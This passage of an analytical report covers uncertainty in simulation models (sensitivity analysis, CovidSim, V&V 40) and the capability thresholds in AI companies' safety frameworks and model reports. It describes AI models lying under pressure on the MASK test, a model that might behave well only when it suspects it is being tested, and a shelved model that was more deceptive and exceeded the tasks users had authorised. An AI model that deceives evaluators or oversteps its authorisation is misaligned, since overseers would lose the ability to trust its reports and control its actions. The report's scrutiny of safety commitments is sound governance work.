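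Monks and colleagues cite a survey of 2,367 papers on agent-based models, in which only 7% used ODD and only 10% made their code available. Grimm and colleagues admit that even authors who use ODD tend to describe the model they have in mind instead of the program they ran. ODD descriptions typically take 5 to 10 pages, and over 30 for complex models, so they often go in supplements that reviewers read less carefully.

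### Varying inputs one at a time or all together

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs determine a simulation's result, which a complete list of inputs doesn't show. Its findings depend on how the modeller does the analysis.

In the invented safety case, the developer expects 10 attackers a year, each with an added 2 in a million chance of success. The acceptance threshold is 100 in a million per year. Suppose the number of attackers could be anywhere from 5 to 40, and the added chance anywhere from 1 to 8 in a million.

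In a *one-at-a-time analysis*, the developer changes one input and holds the other at its expected value. With 40 attackers, the risk is 40 × 2 = 80 in a million. With an added chance of 8 in a million, the risk is 10 × 8 = 80 in a million. Both results are under the threshold, so the developer can truthfully report that neither input changes the verdict by itself. But if both inputs are at the top of their ranges, the risk is 40 × 8 = 320 in a million, more than three times the threshold.

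In a *global analysis*, the developer varies all inputs at once, usually by drawing thousands of random combinations. If all values within each range are equally likely, about 42% of combinations exceed the threshold. If each doubling is equally likely instead, so that 5 to 10 attackers is as likely as 20 to 40, the figure falls to about 16%. Readers therefore need to know the assumed distributions as well as the ranges.

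A global analysis can also measure how much each input matters. A common measure is the first-order Sobol index:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output, X is one input, and Var(Y) is the variance of Y, a measure of its spread. E[Y | X] is the average output for a given value of X. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X. In the example with equally likely values, each input has an index of about 45%. The remaining 9% comes from the interaction between them, which a one-at-a-time analysis misses.

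Even a global sensitivity analysis can miss the input that decides whether the risk crosses the threshold, if the modeller doesn't vary that input. If the developer fixes the number of attackers at 10 and varies only the added chance of success, the risk never goes above 80 in a million, and the share of combinations over the threshold drops from 42% to zero. The number of attackers then has a Sobol index of zero, so a reader who saw only the indices might conclude that it doesn't matter.

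### CovidSim

CovidSim is an agent-based epidemic model that a team at Imperial College London adapted from a model for pandemic influenza. It distributes simulated people across a map of population density and has them meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. On 16 March 2020, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and his colleagues published a report using the model. Cowley (2020) writes in *Neil Ferguson* that the response to the report hastened Britain into lockdown.

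Outsiders could not inspect the original code at the time. Ferguson said it was "all in my head, completely undocumented", according to *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020), a proposal to apply safety-case methods to epidemic models. The team later published an updated version.

Edeling and Crommelin, of the Dutch research institute CWI, describe a sensitivity study of CovidSim that they and colleagues did for a Royal Society programme and published in 2021. The team counted 940 input parameters, many of which, such as the vaccination settings, had no role in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from Imperial, the team chose 60 to vary in exploratory runs, then kept the 19 that seemed to matter. They gave each of the 19 a range based on data or expert opinion and treated all values within it as equally likely.

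The team used an adaptive method, which starts with a few runs and adds more for the parameters that change the output most. This took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. Testing every combination of just three values for each of the 19 parameters would have taken 3¹⁹ runs, or about 1.2 billion.

Both scenarios included isolation of suspected cases, household quarantine, social distancing, and closure of schools and universities. Distancing and closures began when weekly intensive-care admissions rose above one threshold and stopped when they fell below a lower one.

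| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People infected by each case without measures | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care admissions that start and stop the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Variance in deaths due to the three most influential parameters | About 50% | About 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 parameters, without interactions | Just under 80% | About 90% |
| Relative spread of outputs divided by that of inputs | About 3 | About 2 |

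The three parameters were the delay between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before cases began isolating. The first mattered mainly early in the epidemic. The other two describe policy and behaviour rather than the virus. Someone reading a list of 940 values would have had no reason to check these three first.

The March report forecast 8,700 deaths for scenario 1. The average across the team's runs was almost twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times the forecast. For scenario 2, one run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other plausible inputs the model could reach that number in under 200 days.

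Edeling and Crommelin report that CovidSim amplified uncertainty by roughly 300%, meaning that the relative spread of the outputs was about three times that of the inputs. This figure does not measure the error in CovidSim's forecasts. If the inputs were typically uncertain by 20%, the outputs in scenario 1 would be uncertain by about 60%.

The study was limited because the team never varied about 880 of the parameters and relied partly on Imperial's judgement that these were unimportant or unused. They also fixed the infection rate and the intensive-care triggers within each scenario, and these settings clearly mattered. Scenario 1 greatly underpredicted the deaths Britain later recorded, and scenario 2 fitted better but still poorly. In both, infections rose too slowly at first, which suggests that the epidemic had started earlier than the March report assumed. Varying the 19 parameters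 could not correct for a wrong start date.

The modellers have a reasonable defence. Their report did not claim to predict the death count of the following months, and it gave results for several infection rates and triggers. Its main conclusions, that Britain needed several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, are much less sensitive to the inputs than its forecasts are. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain with no measures, and even six times the scenario 1 forecast is about 52,000, roughly a tenth of that. Edeling and Crommelin don't treat their findings as an argument against modelling, and the Imperial team helped with their study. Ferguson told Cowley in July 2020, before the study appeared, that he felt vindicated but had serious regrets.

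But a government that needs to know how many intensive-care beds to prepare can't rely on a ranking of policies. A single forecast may show enough beds even though many plausible combinations of inputs would produce a shortage. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* (August 2020) acknowledged that policymakers and journalists generally prefer one best guess, but warned that leaving out the range can create false confidence. SPI-M-O, the government's modelling group, produced a draft paper on the subject, *Sensitivity analysis of modelling* (2020), which went to the government's scientific advisers on 1 October, more than six months after the March report.

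### How much checking is enough

Few models justify thousands of runs on a supercomputer. The proposal for COVID-19 assurance cases argues that checks should be more rigorous the more a decision depends on the model. It also says that modellers who reuse a model for a new purpose, as the Imperial team did, should show that its original parameters still apply.

Engineers who design medical devices have a detailed method for deciding how much checking a model needs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published it in 2018 as the standard V&V 40, short for verification and validation. Verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing its results with reality. The method has five steps:

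1. *State the question of interest.* This is the decision that someone has to make, such as whether a blood pump damages too many blood cells.
2. *Define the context of use.* The developer specifies what the model will calculate and what other evidence will inform the decision.
3. *Assess the model risk.* This combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm that a wrong decision could cause.
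4. *Set credibility goals.* The standard lists 13 factors, including software quality, the model's inputs and how well its results match experiments. The developer chooses a level of rigour for each, and higher model risk calls for more rigour.
5. *Do the work and judge whether it meets the goals.* If it doesn't, the developer can gather more evidence, rely less on the model, narrow its use or abandon it.

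A published example applies the method to a blood pump that could be used for a few hours during heart surgery or for long-term support of a failing heart. The software and the physics are the same for both uses, but errors matter more in long-term use because damage to the blood can build up, so the developer needs stronger evidence for that use.

At the lowest level of rigour, a developer does no sensitivity analysis on model inputs. At a middle level, the developer tests the inputs it expects to matter, and at the highest, it tests the inputs comprehensively. The CovidSim study fell between the middle and highest levels because it began with a broad list of inputs but relied on expert advice to shorten it.

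The US Food and Drug Administration built on this method in its 2023 guidance for companies that submit simulations of medical devices. Under the guidance, companies should assess whether their planned evidence would be adequate before they collect it, then assess the actual evidence afterwards. The guidance also treats agreement with calibration data as a separate category from validation. It covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, not machine-learning models.

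Neither document sets a general limit on acceptable error. The developer proposes the goals, and reviewers can challenge them. This works best if an independent reviewer sees the proposal early enough to reject it, as the FDA can. A company that both sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them can much more easily settle for weak evidence.

### Applying these norms to a model of AI misuse

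In December 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI and outside collaborators published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Its nine models of cyberattacks estimate how much harm AI adds at different levels of ability. Each model breaks an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause.

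Human experts and language models playing the role of experts estimated how an AI model's scores on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, would translate into real attacks. The human experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random combinations of inputs.

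| Input | Where it comes from | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the two hacking tests | Measured | AI model version, tools allowed, attempts per task |
| Number of attackers and frequency of attacks | Elicited from experts | Number of experts, their answers and the spread |
| Chance of success at each step | Elicited from experts | The exact question, and answers before and after discussion |
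| Damage from a successful attack | Elicited from experts | Types of damage included, and whether the figure is an average |
| Steps that make up an attack | Assumed, using the public catalogue | Steps or types of attack left out |
| Test scores as a guide to real attacks | Assumed | Evidence from defended, real-world systems |

The measured inputs are the easiest to check, but someone has to translate them into attack rates and damage before they can be used to estimate real-world harm. That translation depends on expert judgement, so it needs the most disclosure. Under STRESS, the researchers would report the sample size for each judgement. This is simple for human experts but awkward for simulated ones, because ten answers from one language model may share the same training data and errors, so they are not ten independent opinions. Readers would need to know which language model produced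 the answers, what instructions it received, and how the results change when its answers are left out.

STRESS also calls for details of correlations between inputs, because these correlations can matter more than any single estimate. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. Experts think their estimate of each input could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product could be about nine times too high or too low at the same level of confidence. If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because the experts overestimate AI in general, the factor is 3⁴, or 81. Two teams with the same estimates for every input could therefore publish very different ranges if they assume different correlations.

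The SaferAI team acknowledge that their estimates are very uncertain, but argue that publishing them lets experts identify exactly where they disagree. This is a good reason to publish numbers that nobody should rely on yet, but only if readers can see each input separately and learn how much it affects the result. For a release decision, the most useful addition would be each input's break-even value, meaning the value at which the decision would change.

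By the logic of V&V 40, the same model could be good enough for one purpose and not for another. If a company uses it to decide which of two safeguards to test first, a mistake wastes some time. If the company uses it as the main reason to release a powerful AI system, the model's influence and the possible harm are high, so the evidence would have to meet the most demanding goals. Current models of AI misuse probably fall well short of those goals, which supports Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

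Cyber risk models are easier to test against real events than models of biological attacks. Companies and governments record many cyberattacks every year, so researchers could forecast next year's attacks and then compare the forecasts with what happened. The records are incomplete because many victims don't report attacks, but they would still expose large errors. Biological attacks are much rarer. If one model put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 a year and another put it at 1 in 10,000, a decade would probably pass without an attack, and researchers couldn't tell which model was more accurate.

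## Company safety frameworks: numerical, unpublished and undefined thresholds

Companies set out their capability thresholds in safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The frameworks of xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ in what outsiders can check. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, published two numerical limits and later removed them. Google DeepMind reports whether a model has reached a threshold, but not where the threshold lies. OpenAI says one of its safeguards depends on an ability it has not defined, and a watchdog disputes that reading.

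### xAI's two numerical limits

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (February 2025) included a table of benchmarks (standard tests) with example limits. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, xAI gave the limit as "X% (e.g. 15%)" and listed expert virologists' average score as 22.1%.

The company left these example limits out of the *Risk Management Framework* (2025) that it adopted in August. It set two others, and repeated them in December in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025):

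- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
- The model must lie less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a public test of honesty.

xAI called both limits "risk acceptance criteria", but they are really pass marks. Each one caps a test score, and xAI did not say how much risk remains when a model meets it.

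MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the AI Lab Watch blog, gives an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the model the same question without the role. If the two answers differ, the difference counts as a lie.

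The results below come from that critique, from The Decoder's report on Grok 4.1 and from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

| Model | Share of lies on MASK | Verdict under the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63% | Released before the limit existed |
| Grok 4 | 43% | Pass |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Fail |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% with extended reasoning, 46% without | Pass |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.9%, with new grading | Limit no longer in the framework |

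xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, about a week after it adopted the limit. It did not directly acknowledge the breach. It wrote that the model had weaker dual-use abilities (those with both helpful and harmful uses) than Grok 4, and that the MASK result was no serious concern because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. That may be true, but the framework made no exception for coding models. The critic needed only two public documents to find the breach, which is the kind of accountability that supporters of numerical limits hope for.

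Grok 4.1 passed by one point when it used extended reasoning, and xAI's rule made no allowance for sampling error. A score of 49% on a 1,000-question test has a 95% range of about 46% to 52%, so a result this close does not show which side of the limit the model is on.

### Whether the limits measured the risks

xAI used MASK to judge whether the risk of losing control of a model was acceptable. The test is weak evidence about that risk. It shows whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, so a high score may only mean that the model is obedient. The larger worry is a model that has goals of its own and behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model could get an excellent score on MASK. xAI acknowledged part of this problem in the December framework, where it wrote that a system may change its behaviour if it recognises that it is in a test.

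The 50% threshold is also hard to defend, because xAI gave no reason for it and MASK does not count evasions or refusals as lies. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in 14%, and most of the remaining 23% were evasions. A model that lied in 49% of cases and was honest in the same 14% would have met the threshold.

xAI did explain why it chose this kind of test. It considered exact scenarios for loss of control speculative and hard to specify, so it measured a tendency, deception, that might make many of them worse. It also planned to add limits on other tests. This would justify MASK as a minimum standard of honesty, but a minimum standard of honesty can't show that the risk of losing control is acceptable.

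The limit on restricted queries is closer to the risk it is meant to control, because a model that refuses to answer gives an attacker no help. But an average over a fixed set of questions is a poor measure of how likely a persistent user is to get an answer. If a model answers 1 in 20 queries and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 wordings has about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer. xAI also did not say whether the limit applied to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

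The limit also did not cover what a model does when it acts as an agent, using software tools. In April 2026, while the limit was still in force, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported a violation rate of 0% for harmful chat requests and 30% for AgentHarm. In AgentHarm, testers ask the model to carry out openly malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). A company could therefore meet its published limit with a model that carries out almost a third of such tasks.

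### How the numbers disappeared

Neither limit appears in the current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. Much of its vocabulary comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI promises to release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", to include a margin of security, and to review the "risk tiers" for each kind of risk. The framework does not specify the tiers, the size of the margin or what makes a risk acceptable. The company also writes that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help with cyberattacks, so it matters how much help xAI would consider unacceptable.

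In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI states that the model is "below the FAIF safety thresholds" for dual-use knowledge, and cites the June framework (the FAIF) as the document that defines them. But the June framework contains no such values, so readers cannot work out which threshold Grok 4.6's score of 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test is below. That score is about three times the expert average and more than four times the example limit in the 2025 draft. It does not prove that the model would have failed the draft's limit. According to the critique, the draft limits may have applied to models with their safeguards switched on, and SpaceXAI ran this test with them off.

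SpaceXAI also changed how it grades MASK. The new version, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, which seems reasonable given questions like the one about mammoths. The reported rate fell from 49% for Grok 4.1 to 1.9% for Grok 4.6, but the card gives no score under the old grading, so readers can't tell how much of the drop comes from more honest models. Grading one model both ways would have shown this.

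xAI does not seem to have dropped the limits to rescue a failing model. In its own tests, Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request, and even Grok 4.5 refused about 97%. Both results would probably have met the old limit of 1 in 20, although the test questions may not be the same. The cost of removing the limit will come later, if a future model answers more of these questions and outsiders have no published commitment to compare it with.

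### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind builds its framework around capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The level for cyberattacks is the ability to give attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Below each critical level is an alert threshold. Reaching it is an early warning that the model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

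Google DeepMind reports whether a model has reached each alert threshold, but its published results do not include the values. The main results in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) are a typical example.

| Risk | Result | Alert threshold | Value given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and 0 of 13 newer ones | Reached | No |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate answers, but generally too little detail or novelty to help much | Not reached | No |
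| Automating AI research | Better than the Gemini 2.5 models | Score "substantially below" it | No |
| Harmful manipulation | No significant change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not near it | No |

In other respects the report is quite detailed. Google DeepMind gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. It also disclosed that the model solved two of the 11 by an unintended shortcut and explained why it counted them anyway.

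A reader can use these details to narrow down the cyber threshold a little. Gemini 3 Pro reached it by solving 11 challenges, so if the threshold is a number of hard challenges solved, it is at most 11. The earlier Gemini 2.5 models solved 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in force at the time. If Google DeepMind used the same 12 challenges then and has not changed the threshold, the threshold is at most 6. However, the company has since revised its framework and retired its other cyber tests, so the limit of 6 may not apply.

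The critical level is even less clearly defined. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below it because the model solved none of the 13 newer challenges from start to finish, but did not say how many it would have had to solve to reach it. A copy of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card on ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents, gives the same verdicts for a model with greater cyber ability, which reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Readers cannot tell from these verdicts how much of the safety buffer is left as models improve.

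The threshold for weapons shows why it matters to record the date of each value. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold, and for a time Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had reached the critical level too. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about the same on the virology test, yet did not reach the alert threshold. Between the two assessments, Google DeepMind updated its framework and described the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be true, since its expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time on public information. But Google DeepMind did not say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold, so readers can't tell how much of the different result is due to the new rule and how much to the evidence.

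Google DeepMind has also loosened its definition of an alert threshold. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company promised a set of tests with a "specific" alert threshold. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, an alert threshold "may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments, and other sources of information", so there may be no single value to publish. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may also respond by updating the threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This makes sense when an old test has become too easy, but "not reached" can then mean different things for different models.

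Longer reports do not necessarily fix this. In its 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, a later model, Google states that it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his detailed review *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but complained that he often found scores with "no way to tell what they meant".

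A threshold such as "8 of 12 challenges" is unlikely to help attackers, though some other safety information would. Google DeepMind could publish the threshold without releasing the challenges.

### OpenAI and "long-range autonomy"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for models that reach its High level of dangerous capability. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but was "activating the associated safeguards" anyway.

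Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that OpenAI's framework calls for protections against misalignment in models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, because it did not appear to have put these protections in place before release.

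OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which Fortune explains as the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It said it had tried to clarify the framework's intent in the safety report it released with the model.

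If high cyber capability is enough to require the safeguards, OpenAI broke its commitment. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, whether OpenAI broke it depends on the meaning of "extended periods", which could be an hour or a month. For example, a model might complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours, but almost none that take 40. It would have long-range autonomy if the cut-off were a working day, but not if it were a working week.

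Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical account of the episode, reports that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to assess long-range autonomy, and that it acknowledges on page 29 of the safety report that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI therefore assumed that the model had high cyber capability when it could not show this, but concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust test for it. Google DeepMind's rule is to apply safeguards if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed strong evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

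OpenAI's reading is sensible as a policy, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do damage. But the company explained this reading in the same report that announced the release, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had always interpreted the framework that way. Publishing a definition before the tests would have prevented most of the dispute.

No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the complaint. In July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported new doubts about whether OpenAI was complying with the same safeguard.

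### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

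Withholding a finished model is better evidence of commitment than any sentence in a framework, because it is expensive. But an outsider would need to know which tests the model failed, its scores and the limits to check the decision. Those details became more important in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, because the limits and both models' scores would show whether the company had fixed the problem or relaxed the standard.

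Such limits would fit naturally in the safety cases that OpenAI introduced in 2026 and in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on how the company decides that a risk is acceptable and on risk tiers, including tiers for loss of control.

### Grading twelve frameworks

Vague thresholds are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by six SaferAI researchers, grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the reasons for it, quotations from the framework and a suggested improvement.

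The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would score 54%, which the study calls the "peer ceiling". Companies could therefore triple the median score by copying one another.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
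| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is lowest for risk analysis, the area that includes thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the study's term for an acceptance threshold. The frameworks often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without stating a numerical or verbal condition that an outsider could measure.

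The researchers wanted companies to state the largest risk they would accept, as a probability and a severity, and derive paired thresholds from it, one for the danger a model poses and one for its safeguards. For example, a company might commit to safeguards that block at least 99% of harmful requests if a model scores above 50% on a virology test. It would also explain why blocking 99% keeps the risk within the limit it set, and commit to pausing if the safeguards fell short.

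The most important unstated assumption in these frameworks is how much risk the company will tolerate. Even a company that doesn't state its tolerance sets one when it chooses its safeguards, because it is deciding how much risk to leave. Outsiders then have to infer the tolerance from the safeguards, which makes it hard to criticise. Some companies also judge their risk relative to their competitors' models. Google DeepMind, for example, may take into account that other public models have similar capabilities and few safeguards, which would make the risk added by its own release small. Each decision can be reasonable, but if every company reasons this way, the total risk can rise without any of them exceeding its own limit.

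The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Unless companies record what they changed and why, readers can't easily tell whether a revision was justified. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made even important actions, like pausing development, hard to predict.

The grades have limits. The researchers scored only whether a commitment was present, so a framework could earn credit for a number that measures the wrong thing. They graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also relied on subjective judgement, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the risk management framework that they used as the ideal. A score of 18% therefore shows how far a company is from this ideal, not how safe it is. The finding about risk tolerance is more robust, because anyone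 can check whether a framework includes a stated limit.

Several companies have since revised their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, says the new versions of five leading frameworks are fuller but "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

### Should thresholds be fixed numbers?

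Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 for setting limits in advance. Since then, companies and critics have gained some experience with numbers, mostly test scores.

The main argument for publishing numerical thresholds is accountability. Outsiders noticed that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken a limit because xAI had published it, though the limit was a poor one. The SaferAI researchers add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. When xAI removed its two numbers, anyone could see the change by comparing two documents. If Google DeepMind raised an unpublished alert threshold, outsiders would not know unless the company told them.

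Numerical thresholds should also make models easier to compare, but so far they do so mainly within one company. A limit on lying in the MASK benchmark cannot be compared with a count of cyber challenges, because they measure different things. Even two companies that used the same test would need to agree, to make their results comparable, on how many attempts a model gets and whether its safeguards are on.

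Critics of fixed numbers argue that the science is too immature. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind explains that it set thresholds for automated AI research by holistic judgement and did not try to quantify the risks, because they are abstract and have no historical data. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, describes setting and evaluating cyber thresholds as challenging. A number can hide this uncertainty. xAI gave no more justification for its threshold of "less than 1 out of 2" than it would have needed for "an acceptable level of honesty", although the number looks more rigorous.

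Tests also quickly become too easy for new models. Gemini 2.5 solved 6 of 12 hard cyber challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, and Google DeepMind had to develop a new set. If a company had fixed a threshold on the old set for several years, every new model would soon have crossed it.

Publishing a target may also encourage developers to train their models to meet it. The AI Lab Watch critique warns that MASK would become less meaningful if xAI trained its models to do well on it. A developer could teach a model to be truthful about topics such as mammoths in role-playing prompts, and its score would improve even if it still lied about its own work. Outside testers can reduce this problem by keeping the questions secret from the company, which can still publish a pass mark.

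The alternative is an overall judgement based on many tests, and Mowshowitz observes that companies are moving towards this. He thinks it works if a company has a strong safety culture, and fails completely if its leaders only want to look safe. He finds the three major labs' decisions reasonable so far, but adds that "no one is willing to commit to anything". Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of company wrote a report, which is a strong reason to ask for commitments even from companies that have behaved well.

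These objections are much stronger against a number that decides a release by itself than against one that triggers a review. False precision does less harm in an alert threshold because experts still examine the model before the company decides. Google DeepMind could publish its alert thresholds with dates and reasons, and still change them when a test becomes too easy.

A threshold can also be defined without a number. OpenAI could define long-range autonomy as the ability to complete, without help, most software projects that take a skilled engineer a week. People would still disagree about borderline cases, but they would share a definition of the ability.

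Companies could also keep firm limits but allow exceptions if they publish the reason before release. Under such a rule, xAI could have released Grok Code Fast 1 on its stated grounds that the model was for coding and had weaker dangerous abilities. But it would have had to admit that the model failed the test and explain why a coding agent that lies under pressure is less risky than a chatbot that does.

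## Model reports of 2025: test scores without stated pass marks

In a model report, a developer applies its framework to one model. It lists the safety tests, gives the scores and concludes whether the model has a dangerous ability. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch blog, argued that the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support their conclusions. Many of the scores looked strong, and some matched those of human experts. The companies still concluded that most of their models lacked dangerous abilities, and they usually did not explain why or say what score would have changed that conclusion.

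A low score rules out a dangerous ability only if the test is easier than the harmful task it stands in for. A high score on such a test doesn't show whether the model has the ability, so the developer then needs a harder test or a different argument. Luca Righetti, of the governance institute GovAI, applied this reasoning to OpenAI's earlier model o1-preview in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024); CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. He asked whether the tests were clearly easier than helping a novice. He couldn't say exactly how hard one of them was, because OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific had not shared example questions.

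### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published in April 2025, placed o3 below the company's High threshold for biological risk. It said OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross that threshold. It did not state a score that would have put o3 above the threshold.

In its discussion, OpenAI compares the models with people on three of the four biology tests. On virology questions, every version beat the average human score of 40%. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every version scored below the experts' consensus (54%), and only one beat the median expert (42%). That version could browse the web, and OpenAI had trained it to answer unsafe requests. On questions about tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up by doing the work, o3 beat an expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but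 not the consensus (80%).

Stein-Perlman's summary that OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed experts on these three tests overstates the results on the protocol questions. But the missing pass mark matters more when results are mixed, because o3 would have passed the tacit knowledge test if OpenAI's mark was the 80th-percentile expert, but failed if it was the consensus.

OpenAI also did not publish the threshold it used for its hacking tests. It wrote that o3 did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, of which o3 solved 59% when given 12 attempts at each. Stein-Perlman points out that another OpenAI system, Deep Research, had scored 70% on such challenges, and OpenAI had not judged that dangerous either. If OpenAI scored both systems the same way against a single threshold, that threshold was above 70%.

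### Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Stein-Perlman wrote, the current version of Google's report was the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May. Google concluded that the model could not significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties, because it did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Google based this conclusion on experts' qualitative judgement of the model's answers. It did not say how many stages there are, or how many the model would have to get someone through, and how reliably, to change the conclusion.

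The card narrows down the unpublished alert threshold for cyberattacks further than the Gemini 3 Pro report does. An experimental version from March solved 4 of 12 hard challenges, and Google reported that it had reached the threshold. If the threshold was a number of hard challenges solved, it was at most 4 at the time.

Even a published pass mark would mean little without the scoring method. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, a score of 1 matches a good human solution. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. If the pass mark had been 0.5, the change of method alone would have changed the result. Google later explained that it had set its alert threshold for this test above human performance because tasks that are short and need little context are unusually easy for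 AI.

Stein-Perlman also suspects that developers often get weaker performance from their models than a determined user would. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, while METR had earlier got 0.51 on the same part from that model's predecessor. Anthropic warned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable because the infrastructure differed, but a reader can't tell how much of the gap this might explain.

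### Claude 4

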